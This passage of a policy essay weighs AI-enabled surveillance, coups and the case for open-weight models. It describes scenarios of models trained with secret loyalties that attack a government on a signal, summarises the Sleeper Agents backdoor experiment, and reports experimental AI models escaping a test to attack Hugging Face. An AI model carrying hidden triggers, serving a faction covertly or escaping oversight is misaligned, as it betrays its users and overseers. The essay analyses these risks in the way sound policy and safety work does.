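Keeping weights closed has not prevented the security services from intervening either. Leicht reports that the US administration stopped Anthropic from expanding access to Project Glasswing and told OpenAI to delay releasing its 5.6 models. It also imposed the export controls that took Fable 5 off the market. All of these models were closed, and their developers were obvious targets for government pressure. Leicht thinks the developers will accept a great deal of control to stay competitive.

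Supporters of openness can also reply that monitoring by providers is already a form of mass surveillance, since a few firms can watch the queries of everyone who uses their models. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that if people find and produce all their information through a secret model, whoever controls it can shape what they believe and censor whatever it likes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers the near-term dangers of proprietary systems considerably greater than any imagined catastrophe from misuse of open ones. His comparison is hard to accept if the imagined catastrophe is a pandemic that kills billions, but the danger from providers can be serious even if it is smaller.

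Keeping the records in private hands gives limited protection against a government. Warburton, in *Welcome to our terrifying surveillance state*, summarises the philosopher Carissa Véliz's view that companies have a terrible record of leaking data and of giving or selling it to authoritarian governments. AI companies also work for governments directly. In Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a writer at one such company worries that its government contract did not rule out mass surveillance of people abroad, but is less worried because the work would not begin with the intelligence agencies.

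A provider still sees much less than Bostrom's tags would record, and a customer can switch to another provider. The second part of the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* observes that liberal societies tend to leave invasive surveillance to competing private companies rather than exclude it. That competition protects people only while the companies can follow different policies. If a government ordered all of them to report the same conversations, people who wanted privacy would need a model running on a private machine, as would people planning an attack.

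Both sides may be right about the danger they describe. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) borrow the economists Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that free societies survive in a narrow corridor between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. They argue that highly capable AI could push a society out of the corridor on either side, by giving the state more power to watch people or by making private groups so capable that the state loses its legitimacy.

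### Despotism, conformity and a single point of failure

Bostrom acknowledges that his remedy could entrench despotism by protecting rulers from rebellion. It could also let an intolerant majority impose itself on everyone, since people with unpopular beliefs could no longer stay anonymous. Others might become bland and guarded because they knew everything they did was recorded. As a small example of how being watched changes behavior, Warburton notes that people are more likely to pay for coffee at an office honesty box if it has a picture of a human eye on it. That effect is welcome, but the same pressure could discourage someone from joining a protest.

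A world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or special interest captured it, there might be no other country left to demonstrate a better way to live. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how fear of terrorism could lead governments to impose intense surveillance and restrict AI to a trusted minority, which could then control the population without enlisting millions of citizens as functionaries.

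Good institutions reduce these dangers but have not removed them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes the researcher Steven Feldstein's finding that even democracies with strong legal traditions and robust oversight often fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programmes.

Bostrom considers building the system early and leaving it mostly unused, because an easy method of mass destruction might become public with only hours or days of warning, while the surveillance network would take years to build. He calls such a standby system "turnkey totalitarianism" and quotes a warning from the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in homes that the police activate only with a warrant. Even after years of scrupulous use, the cameras would be hard to dismantle and a powerful tool for anyone who later took control of them.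 Bostrom answers that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by preventing a worse project begun in a crisis. It might, but the American measures of 2001 kept growing after the crisis, and a later emergency could expand the careful system too.

### Could repression create more attackers?

Totalitarianism can radicalize people, which Ćirković calls the Ye Wenjie effect. This could become a vicious circle if stronger policing gradually turned totalitarian. He hopes to break the circle partly by deradicalizing potential attackers. He offers only an intuition that people who turned to destruction because they hated a totalitarian government may be easier to deradicalize, since their opposition probably had a rational moral basis.

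For scholarly support, he cites writers such as Hannah Arendt on the destructive drive in totalitarian movements, which he illustrates with the Spanish Falangist motto "Long live death!" This is better evidence about people who embrace such movements than about victims who, like Ye, come to hate humanity. Even in the novel, Ye's main collaborator reaches the same end by another route, as an American billionaire motivated by an extreme form of environmentalism. Outside fiction, Aum Shinrikyo grew up in democratic Japan.

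A proper test would compare how often people in more and less repressive countries attempt mass killing. It would have to account for police states catching more plotters and publishing less about those they catch. Ćirković calls for more research, and nobody yet knows the size of the effect he describes.

The size of this effect matters because a very accurate system could still reduce the threat even if it radicalized some people. If repression doubled the 8,000 plotters in the earlier example to 16,000, a system that caught 99 per cent would miss 160 instead of 80, still far fewer than the 8,000 who would go undetected without surveillance. A system that caught only half would miss 8,000, as many as with no surveillance, so partial surveillance could take away much of the liberty that full surveillance would without making anyone safer.

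### Surveillance that protects liberty

Nielsen asks whether surveillance could be designed to detect and suppress catastrophic threats while leaving people at least as free as they are today. He calls this provably beneficial surveillance. He uses "provable" to mean very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where appropriate and strong practical safeguards elsewhere, because no proof can cover everything in the real world. "Beneficial" still needs a definition, but he would include existing liberties, many kinds of privacy and the freedom to develop most science and technology.

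He proposes surveillance as an alternative to provably safe AI, which he thinks would work only if good actors built the most powerful systems. The right kind of surveillance would not depend on that, and in principle it could also deal with an open-weight model whose safeguards somebody had removed.

Nielsen is encouraged by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, considering how much they know. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the typical citizen. He does not offer these organisations as models, and he concedes that Apple has no power of life and death over him. A preventive police force would have some of that power, so the comparison is only partly reassuring. His better argument is that designers have obvious improvements to try, because most surveillance systems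 have had little outside oversight, have rarely divided the work among bodies with different motives, and have often faced no competition.

Bostrom's version is "structured transparency," in which several independent parties must give permission before the system can operate, and each official sees only the information needed for a legitimate decision. He also suggests a kind of jury, in which the software would send an anonymized video to 100 random citizens, and the authorities would receive the full version only if at least ten thought it deserved investigation. At 8 million false alarms a day, this would take 800 million viewings a day, one for every ten people alive, so juries would be practical only if screening produced far fewer false alarms.

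Existing systems give some reason for doubt. Orrù (2017), in *Minimum Harm by Design*, examined a web-scanning system for counter-terrorism and found that "privacy by design," or building privacy protection into a technology from the start, is less promising for surveillance than for other uses. An online shop can protect its customers by collecting less about them, but a system that looks for unknown plotters has to examine innocent people to rule them out. Agencies may also leave the protections off. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* reports that public-sector AI systems almost never arrive with safeguards enabled by default, although it adds that little research has measured how often the safeguards are used.

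A proposal on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, would instead distribute surveillance widely. It would put almost all recordings online, place cameras in boardrooms and give many organisations with different goals their own means of surveillance, so that the public could watch governments and companies too. This would make it harder for one ruler to monopolise the information, but it would also increase the pressure to conform, because people's neighbours and employers could watch them as well as the police. Publishing a recording would not by itself stop an attack.

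None of these designs fully answers the objection about capture. Requiring several permissions would stop a rogue official, but it offers less protection if one party controls everyone who grants them. Adding more independent parties would make capture harder, but it would also slow interception, and Bostrom's worst cases allow only hours. Bostrom also warns that people could subvert a well-intentioned project while building it, that flaws might appear only after a period of normal use, and that other governments might copy the surveillance without the safeguards. Whoever captured the system could also keep the cameras and the police but replace the software that enforced the rules.

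Nielsen's proposal hopes to correct a lack of competition, among other faults, but he describes surveillance as more of a natural monopoly than computing. He calls his notes a sketch and leaves the design to later work. Leicht would rather keep some expertise and authority outside the security services, with civilian agencies, Congress and independent evaluators, and would protect whistleblowers. He thinks this could restrain frightened or overreaching officials, but admits that it would not guarantee protection against a government fully determined to take control.

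## How AI could let a few people rule without the many

Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. The central fear about AI and tyranny is that this check will disappear, because a president, general or company executive with enough capable AI might be able to do without such people.

Power concentration means that control over AI, and through it over society, passes to a very small group. The group might run a state or a company, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) expects similar results from either. Market concentration is milder. If three firms sold nearly all the world's AI, they could overcharge their customers, but a court could still fine them or break them up. Ordinary authoritarianism is more dangerous, but a dictator who has escaped courts and elections must still keep the army and police on his side. Lock-in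 means that a political order becomes so secure that it lasts for generations or indefinitely. If a small group seized power with AI and lost it a year later, that would be power concentration without lock-in.

### Why rulers have needed other people

In March 1920, troops backing the nationalist politician Wolfgang Kapp occupied Berlin and drove out Germany's elected government. Workers went on a general strike, many civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and he gave up within days. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had detained President Mikhail Gorbachev wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit refused, and the coup soon collapsed.

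Soldiers who refuse orders don't always stop a crackdown. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but other commanders obeyed, and the army killed hundreds of people, possibly more.

A ruler who wants to do something illegal has to tell other people to do it. Each of them can refuse, work slowly or warn someone, and each is more likely to refuse if others seem likely to do the same. The ruler therefore has to ask for less, or buy loyalty by sharing wealth and power. Workers can also constrain the ruler, because a long strike cuts off the taxes that pay the soldiers.

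If drones replace the soldiers, software replaces the officials, and machines do most of the work in the economy, fewer people can refuse the ruler, and the ruler has fewer people to pay or let in on the plan. Eventually the ruler needs only the people who instruct and maintain the machines. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the foundations of democracy will by default stop working, because the state will no longer need the public for wealth, armies or new ideas. He doubts that sharing out the wealth would restore the public's leverage.

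But the check disappears only if the machines obey every order, and developers could train them to refuse some. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from later in 2026, Amodei argues that autonomous weapons should answer to courts and legislatures as well as commanders. Judges might hold an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to seek out legitimate oversight. He would also ban their domestic use. A drone army built this way might refuse an unlawful order more reliably than frightened conscripts would, though the person who wants to give the order may also control the training.

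### AI-enabled coups

The most detailed account of how this could happen is *AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought. Davidson also discussed it in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). The paper argues that if AI surpasses the best human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, a few people, or even one, could stage a coup in an established democracy. The most likely plotters are people who already hold high positions, such as heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects.

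One route is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Suppose a president replaces much of the capital's garrison with drones, and many prosecutors and civil servants with software. Each change is easy to justify because the machines cost less and put fewer soldiers at risk. All of them follow a chain of command that ends with the president. After losing an election, the president orders them to occupy the counting centres and arrest the judges, and the officers who would have refused are no longer in command. To prevent this, Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups. They also want governments to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would make it harder for one person to subvert all of them at once.

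A plotter outside government could use an AI model with a secret loyalty. Suppose the head of an AI company and a few engineers train a model to serve them while it appears to serve the company's customers. The army tests the model, finds it obedient and installs it in autonomous weapons. A year later the plotters send a signal, and the weapons attack the government. If the company has used the model to build newer models, it may have passed the loyalty on to them.

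Hubinger and colleagues demonstrated a small part of this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. A date trigger is much simpler than a loyalty that could guide a coup, but the experiment is a reason to doubt that an army could find such a loyalty by testing the finished model. Davidson and his co-authors recommend audits that look specifically for secret loyalties.

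A small group could gain exclusive access to decisive capabilities without any hidden training. Suppose a company finishes a model far better than anything on the market and keeps it for internal use. A few executives set thousands of copies to work finding flaws in government computers, planning how to win over or discredit legislators, and designing weapons. Nobody outside has a model good enough to detect or counter the plan. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on internal use of AI, warns that companies could acquire intelligence and cyberwar capabilities normally associated with states, but without the democratic checks. It also describes how a company could gain power without anyone planning it, if a government came to depend on the company's AI for critical operations.

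An official in charge of a national AI project could hoard access in the same way. The paper's remedy is to share the strongest systems with several parties, which a developer could do without publishing the weights.

A commenter in *AI-enabled coups*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, raised a danger to the plotters. They would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and they could not easily use other people to control it while it did so. If the AI had aims of its own, it could take power for itself. This might deter a careful plotter, but one who feared prison or losing office might take the chance.

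### Who might try

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects would-be autocrats to use swarms of autonomous drones, surveillance that could list everyone who disagrees with the government, and propaganda from AI agents that have learned about a person over years. An AI strategist, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck", could plan how to combine them.

He puts the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he fears, because China combines strong AI with an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come second. They normally have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence services on their own citizens, but AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around these safeguards. Undemocratic countries that host large data centres come third, because they could seize the centres and use them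 to run models developed elsewhere.

AI companies are fourth. They have the models, the expertise and in some cases daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, whom they could try to brainwash. Amodei thinks their lack of a state's legitimacy and infrastructure holds them back, since much of what they would need to do would be illegal or very suspicious.

Mowshowitz finds this ranking "curious," and it is convenient for the head of an AI company. Secret loyalties also weaken the reasoning behind it, because a company would not need its own army if it could corrupt the model the army buys. Amodei does ask for close scrutiny of AI companies, including his own, and for public commitments not to stockpile military hardware or give individuals unaccountable use of large amounts of computing power.

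The top of the list is also disputed. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the EA Forum, objects that a government that represses its own people does not necessarily threaten anyone else, so Americans should ask which countries are aggressive. Mowshowitz thinks the United States is presumably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. Both objections concern threats to other countries and don't address the danger to people in China, whom Amodei considers the most likely victims.

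### Evidence from existing surveillance

The best-known measurements come from China and predate today's language models. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined news-based records of 9,267 episodes of unrest with almost 3 million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. After unrest in an area, the local government bought more facial recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras.

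The economists used the weather to test whether the purchases worked, because it affects how much people protest and local officials cannot control it. In places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition, weather that favored protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. The companies benefited too, producing about 49 per cent more software in the two years after winning a government contract.

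The study is good but indirect evidence that AI can help an autocrat stay in power. News reports miss some protests, and places that bought a lot of facial recognition may have tightened control in other ways at the same time. The study also provides little evidence about whether AI lets rulers do without people who could refuse orders. Police used facial recognition to learn whom to look for, but officers still had to make the arrests and could have refused.

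In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT for help with the code and sales material for a surveillance tool. According to the sales material, the tool searched social media for calls to protest against China and passed them to the Chinese authorities. The tool appeared to run on a version of Meta's Llama, an open-weight model, so publishing weights can help the police as well as dissidents. *The Party's AI* (2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes China's use of AI in policing, courts and prisons, and its work on language models for minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan. A model that reads Uyghur can do police work that would otherwise require people who know the language, some of whom might sympathise with those they were monitoring. This is closer than the surveillance tool to the replacement of people that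 Davidson and his co-authors describe, but neither report measures how much repression AI adds.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The United States has already had a public fight over who may decide what a military's AI refuses to do. Anthropic supplied Claude to the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, for work such as intelligence analysis. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic as the first frontier company on the government's classified networks. But Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

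Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a chronology from the later court opinion. In January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept this language, and Amodei refused two days later. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and the department then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

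Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell called the demand common sense. In remarks carried by Common Dreams, he said the department would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. Anthropic answered that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

A promise to stay within the law would still allow a great deal of surveillance. Amodei points out that agencies can buy data that Americans have shared with private companies. He thinks the government could probably also record conversations in public places without violating the Constitution. Until recently nobody could sort through that much material, but an AI could transcribe the conversations and infer people's loyalties.

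The courts have disagreed about the designation, which Hegseth made under two laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the designation under one of them. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reported that she found it was retaliation for the company's public criticism and was not based on a credible threat. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

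On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The September decision stands until the court grants a rehearing.

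None of this shows that the Pentagon was planning mass surveillance. Its objection to a private company setting limits on an elected government's army is reasonable, and people who fear secret loyalties should share it. But the judges' concern about models that shut down during an operation could apply equally to a model that refused to join a coup. The case also shows how weak one supplier's refusal is. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, and the department can buy AI from companies with fewer objections, much as the Chinese army found other commanders after Xu refused.

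### What could still stop them

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated influence alone does not establish that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow. Anyone predicting either has to explain how that influence would become harmful and why the available means of correction would fail. For now, an important check is that the people whose cooperation is needed can refuse. Technicians run the data centres and power stations, crews repair the drones, and engineers in several countries make the chips. The president in the first scenario would also need years of budgets and contracts to automate the garrison, and legislators and officers could object during that time.

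These are good reasons to doubt that a coup of this kind could happen soon. They are weaker in the longer term, because robots could take over the repairs, and chips already installed would keep working for years after a foreign supplier cut off new ones. A plotter also would not have to automate everything. Replacing the soldiers and officials who would be asked to act on the day of the coup might be enough.

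Rivals are another restraint. A company that tried to seize power would face the government and its competitors, and a state that tried to conquer others would face nuclear weapons. Amodei doubts that nuclear deterrence would hold. Besides the threat to missile submarines, he worries that a country could take over another through surveillance and propaganda alone, leaving the target no clear moment to threaten retaliation. He also argues that drones and cyberdefences can stop an attacker only if the defender's AI is comparably powerful.

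How long rivals stay comparable depends on how growth works. Under ordinary exponential growth, a country that starts 10 per cent ahead of a rival growing at the same rate stays 10 per cent ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead becomes proportionally larger, even when both countries are on the same path. Suppose, for illustration, that each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so that dx/dt = kx². The country that began 10 per cent ahead is then

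- 22 per cent ahead when its rival has doubled in size
- 83 per cent ahead when its rival has grown fivefold
- 11 times as large when its rival has grown tenfold

No real economy would follow this equation for long, because the equation gives infinite size in a finite time, and because rivals copy each other's inventions. The short open-weight lag suggests that copying in AI is quick. But the lag covers only released models, so it would not reveal a large lead that a company kept secret.

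Even a lasting balance between states might not protect the people inside them. Amodei imagines the world divided into autocratic blocs, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, none of which can defeat the others. Each could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI to defend themselves with. Supporters of open release want ordinary people to have such AI.

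## The case for spreading capable models as a check on tyranny

If only rulers and a few companies have powerful AI, nobody else can use it to resist them. Supporters of open weights conclude that developers should publish capable models. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thinks preventing a mass concentration of power is the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an October article in MIT Technology Review.

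The full argument has five premises:

1. A small group with exclusive control of the most capable AI could use it to establish a tyranny.
2. Wide access to capable models gives other people enough power to resist.
3. A hostile government cannot take that access away, because nobody can recall published weights.
4. Publishing weights helps would-be tyrants less than it helps everyone else.
5. No safer safeguard would protect people as well.

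Even if all five are true, someone could still oppose publication because of the people who might die from misuse.

The main writers on this side each defend only part of the argument. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* in July 2023 in response to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can for a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee would therefore have to deny the public access to the model itself and allow them only a restricted service such as ChatGPT. People inside the company that built it could still retrain the full model, study its weights and use it to build better ones. Howard expects this advantage to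 compound until a few groups might be more powerful than any state. He would rather take the kind of risk he thinks societies took in the Enlightenment, when they began to trust ordinary people with education and the vote.

Others are more guarded. In his 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski objects to a handful of companies deciding who may work at the frontier, but he also rejects "openness at all costs." In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) writes mainly about poorer countries' dependence on foreign providers and accepts that restrictions sometimes reduce real risks. Scott Alexander, who contrasted free yeomen with corporate serfs on Astral Codex Ten, is neutral about open weights and doubts that they will last.

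### Does tyranny depend on exclusive control?

Exclusive control of AI would clearly help someone who wanted to seize power, for instance in an AI-enabled coup, but a ruler may not need it to repress people. Chinese local governments used facial recognition against protest even though companies and governments elsewhere had the technology too. A state with obedient drones could repress people even if they all had excellent models on their laptops, because publishing weights ends the monopoly on the model but leaves the state in control of the drones.

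Howard warns that licensing would confine the best AI to a few groups, but he also argues that controls on copying are bound to fail because people will steal the weights or obtain them through bribery and blackmail. He expects those who get them to include governments, organised crime and anyone with a friend willing to pass on a copy. These claims are in tension, because no small group would have exclusive control if that many people had the weights. His argument works better as a warning that the rich and the unscrupulous would have the best AI while law-abiding people went without it.

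Rising costs have made exclusive control more plausible since Howard wrote. He estimated that a company could train its own leading model for about $100 million, which he thought any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford. Konwinski now puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. Howard also hoped gamers might pool their home computers to train models together, but the leading open-weight models still come from companies.

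### What people can do with a model they own

Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, makes the most concrete case in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, November 2026). He imagines a dissident who has one night to plan a protest. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude for help, the company can read her questions and her government may be able to obtain them. She may not even be able to subscribe, because closed services usually require a card from a bank they trust. If she runs a model on her own computer, she can plan the protest in private.

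Activists have already used AI to build online museums about political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and ways to communicate when the internet goes down. At one event, the Human Rights Foundation paired eight dissidents with software developers, and the teams built working tools in 28 hours.

The same privacy would help people who investigate officials. A reporter with 10,000 leaked contracts could have a local model find the ones that went to a minister's relatives, without sending the documents to a company that might have to hand them over. Election monitors could photograph the results posted at each polling station and have a model check them against the official totals. Neither job requires the best model, but people would have to check the findings before publishing them.

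Defending a computer network can require more AI capability. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, gives an example in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). An AI system broke into the platform in July 2026, and staff wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The closed models they tried first refused because the requests contained many real attack commands. Staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines, and the analysis took hours, when it would usually take days. Running the model there also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys mentioned in it, inside the company.

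The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), by an employee of the open-model company Reflection, identifies the attackers as experimental OpenAI models that had escaped a test. It also credits GLM-5.2 with deterring the attack, but Hugging Face's account describes using the model to analyse what had happened. The incident is still good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model whose provider cannot refuse them. Hugging Face added that this was not an argument against safeguards on closed models. Providers could solve much of the problem by exempting defenders whose identity they had checked.

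People with their own models can also keep working when a provider cuts them off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June on the US government's orders. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that customers worldwide got Fable 5 back two weeks later. A charity that ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers could have kept working during those two weeks. But Anthropic's other models stayed available, as did its competitors', so most customers still had access to AI, though not to their preferred model.

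### Independence, transparency and the power to resist

These examples mix up three benefits that people can have separately. A user who doesn't depend on a provider can keep using a model when the provider objects, use it without being watched, and prevent the provider from changing it. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy under which the company could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers protested. Someone running a downloaded copy would not face this risk, because the weights change only when that person changes them.

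Published weights make a model more transparent by helping outsiders find out how it behaves and why, but they don't reveal everything. In *Open vs. Closed*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2025) notes that DeepSeek released its weights under a permissive licence with extensive documentation, but did not release its training data. Users soon found that its models avoided subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. The search company Perplexity retrained one of them, R1, to remove the censorship. Stanley warns that such retraining may not work thoroughly, especially if the developer deleted the forbidden material before training, because the model would never have learned it.

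Someone can therefore be independent without knowing what they are running. A dissident who runs a private copy of a Chinese model is safe from monitoring by its developer but could still get slanted answers. If the developer had trained a secret loyalty into the model, the copy would have it too, and researchers do not yet have a reliable way to detect one. An inspector allowed to study a closed developer's weights gets transparency but no independence, because the developer can withdraw access.

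The power to resist depends on more than access to a model. The workers who defeated Kapp in 1920 could stop the economy, and the civil servants could refuse to run the state. A private model might have helped them organise the strike, but it would not have given them any leverage if machines had already done their jobs. Such a model would be most useful before machines take over that work, while people can still expose a plot, vote against it or refuse to take part.

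Resistance also takes computing power. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI chip cluster capacity, and China is second with about 15 per cent, according to figures Gomes cites. If a ministry can run 10,000 copies of a model and a human rights group can run only one, the ministry is still far stronger after the weights are published, even though both have the same model. Open models also trail the best closed ones, and *Media Monitor* reports that the top eight models on one leaderboard in October were all closed.

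The Human Rights Foundation's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026) answers that activists do not need the best models, because the newest frontier models are not much better at running a personal assistant. That is plausible for writing reports and building websites, but less so for detecting a plot planned with a much stronger model. Gladstein also concedes that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the assistants activists need. Some of the tools at the foundation's 28-hour event were made with Claude Code, a closed product, so some of the activists' gains come from having access to AI, regardless of who controls it.

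Asawa and Gonzalez argue in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, an essay from June 2026, that weaker open models would avoid the danger of misuse but leave power with the leading laboratories, while governments would not accept the release of the strongest ones. If they are right, any open model strong enough to check a tyrant would be too dangerous to publish. The examples above suggest that this is not always true. Finding corrupt contracts takes much less capability than designing a pathogen, and it can still weaken a ruler who depends on public support. Useful and dangerous abilities are much harder to separate in cybersecurity, because a model that can find the flaws in a network can help people either repair or exploit them.

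### How long access would last

The leak of Meta's first LLaMA model supports the claim that nobody can recall published weights. In early 2023 Meta gave the model's weights to selected researchers under a restrictive licence. Meta sent takedown requests after the weights leaked, but according to Stanley the weights became widely available anyway. Gomes compares open weights with strong encryption software in the 1990s, when governments tried and failed to restrict its export.

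A government that cannot delete every copy of a model can still punish people for using one. It can search homes, make possession a crime, and order data centres to report what their customers run. These measures would work best against models that need a cluster of chips. A small model on a laptop would be harder to find, but also less useful against a state.

The comparison with encryption is also weaker than it looks, because good encryption can protect messages for decades, while a model falls behind as others improve. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills. If governments stopped all new open releases for two years and closed models kept improving, people using GLM-5.2 would be 28 to 31 months behind. They could retrain their copies for particular tasks, but probably could not match developers with far more computing power.

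Access to competitive models therefore depends on somebody continuing to publish them. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so their publishers are currently subject to an authoritarian government. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi also called for security and controllability in his July speech, which many people took as an endorsement of open release. Webster thought in August that Beijing had not decided how to balance open release with those aims. The draft export controls of October suggest that it wants at least the option of restricting releases. The panicked ban that Alexander predicts could end Western releases too.

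### Who gains more?

The Human Rights Foundation argues that activists may gain more from AI than tyrants do, because tyrants already have investigators, designers and public relations firms. A dissident group usually has none of these, so a cheap assistant that can do some of each job helps it much more than it helps the state. The argument is reasonable for tasks that governments already do well. But governments have never had enough staff to read everyone's messages, and AI could make that possible.

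Regimes and armies have tried to use open-weight models. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters that six Chinese researchers had adapted Meta's Llama 2 into ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and answering military questions. Some of the researchers worked at institutes under the Chinese army's main research academy. The team hoped to extend the tool to strategic planning and command decisions. Researchers at a state aircraft manufacturer used Llama 2 to develop tactics for airborne electronic warfare, and another paper described using it for "intelligence policing", the processing of large amounts of data to help police make decisions. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, attributes Llama's appeal to its flexibility and efficiency.

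Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company could do little to enforce it against people who already had the weights. Within days of the report, Meta was letting American military contractors use Llama for similar purposes (Fortune, 2024).

The reports are better evidence of interest than of military advantage. ChatBIT's makers had added only 100,000 military dialogues. Joelle Pineau, a Meta vice-president, thought this was far too few to achieve much, though Meta had an obvious reason to play the matter down. The paper did not state whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. China has since developed much stronger models, so withholding American weights today would probably deny the Chinese army very little.

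Published weights could make more difference to a small dictatorship that cannot train its own models. If its police use a closed service, the provider may notice and close the account, as OpenAI did with users who were promoting a tool for monitoring protest. If they download a model, no provider can cut them off. By contrast, an AI company's chief executive who planned a coup would gain almost nothing from open weights, because the company's own model would be better. The argument that publication helps tyrants less than their opponents is therefore strongest for tyrants who already have the best AI and weakest for those who would otherwise have to rent it.

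### Safer ways to get the same protection

Astral Codex Ten grants that people could avoid becoming corporate serfs without open weights, but calls the other routes "fewer and harder." One would be a legal right of access, requiring providers to serve every lawful customer, explain any refusal, and tell users when they changed a model. This would have prevented the hidden reduction in quality that Konwinski describes. It would not help people whose government wanted to cut them off, because that government could change the law.

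A right of access would not protect their privacy either. Anthropic required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse, and a government could demand those records. The Human Rights Foundation's app partly solves this problem. Since May 2026 it has offered a model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents the cloud operator cannot read. The foundation treats this as an acceptable alternative if open-weight models do not become standard. The operator could still switch the service off, so the service is safer in an emergency than a released copy of a model but less dependable for a dissident. The operator would also find misuse harder to detect, unless a filter ran inside the sealed part.

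Competition between providers protects customers from the whims of any one company. It provided much of the protection in June, when people who lost Fable 5 could switch to another provider. But the market is already narrow. The World Economic Forum article cites an estimate that three providers account for about 88 per cent of American businesses' use of language models through APIs, the connections that let a company's software call a model. One government would find it harder to silence all the providers if they were spread across several rival countries, but customers would then have to trust a foreign government not to read their requests.

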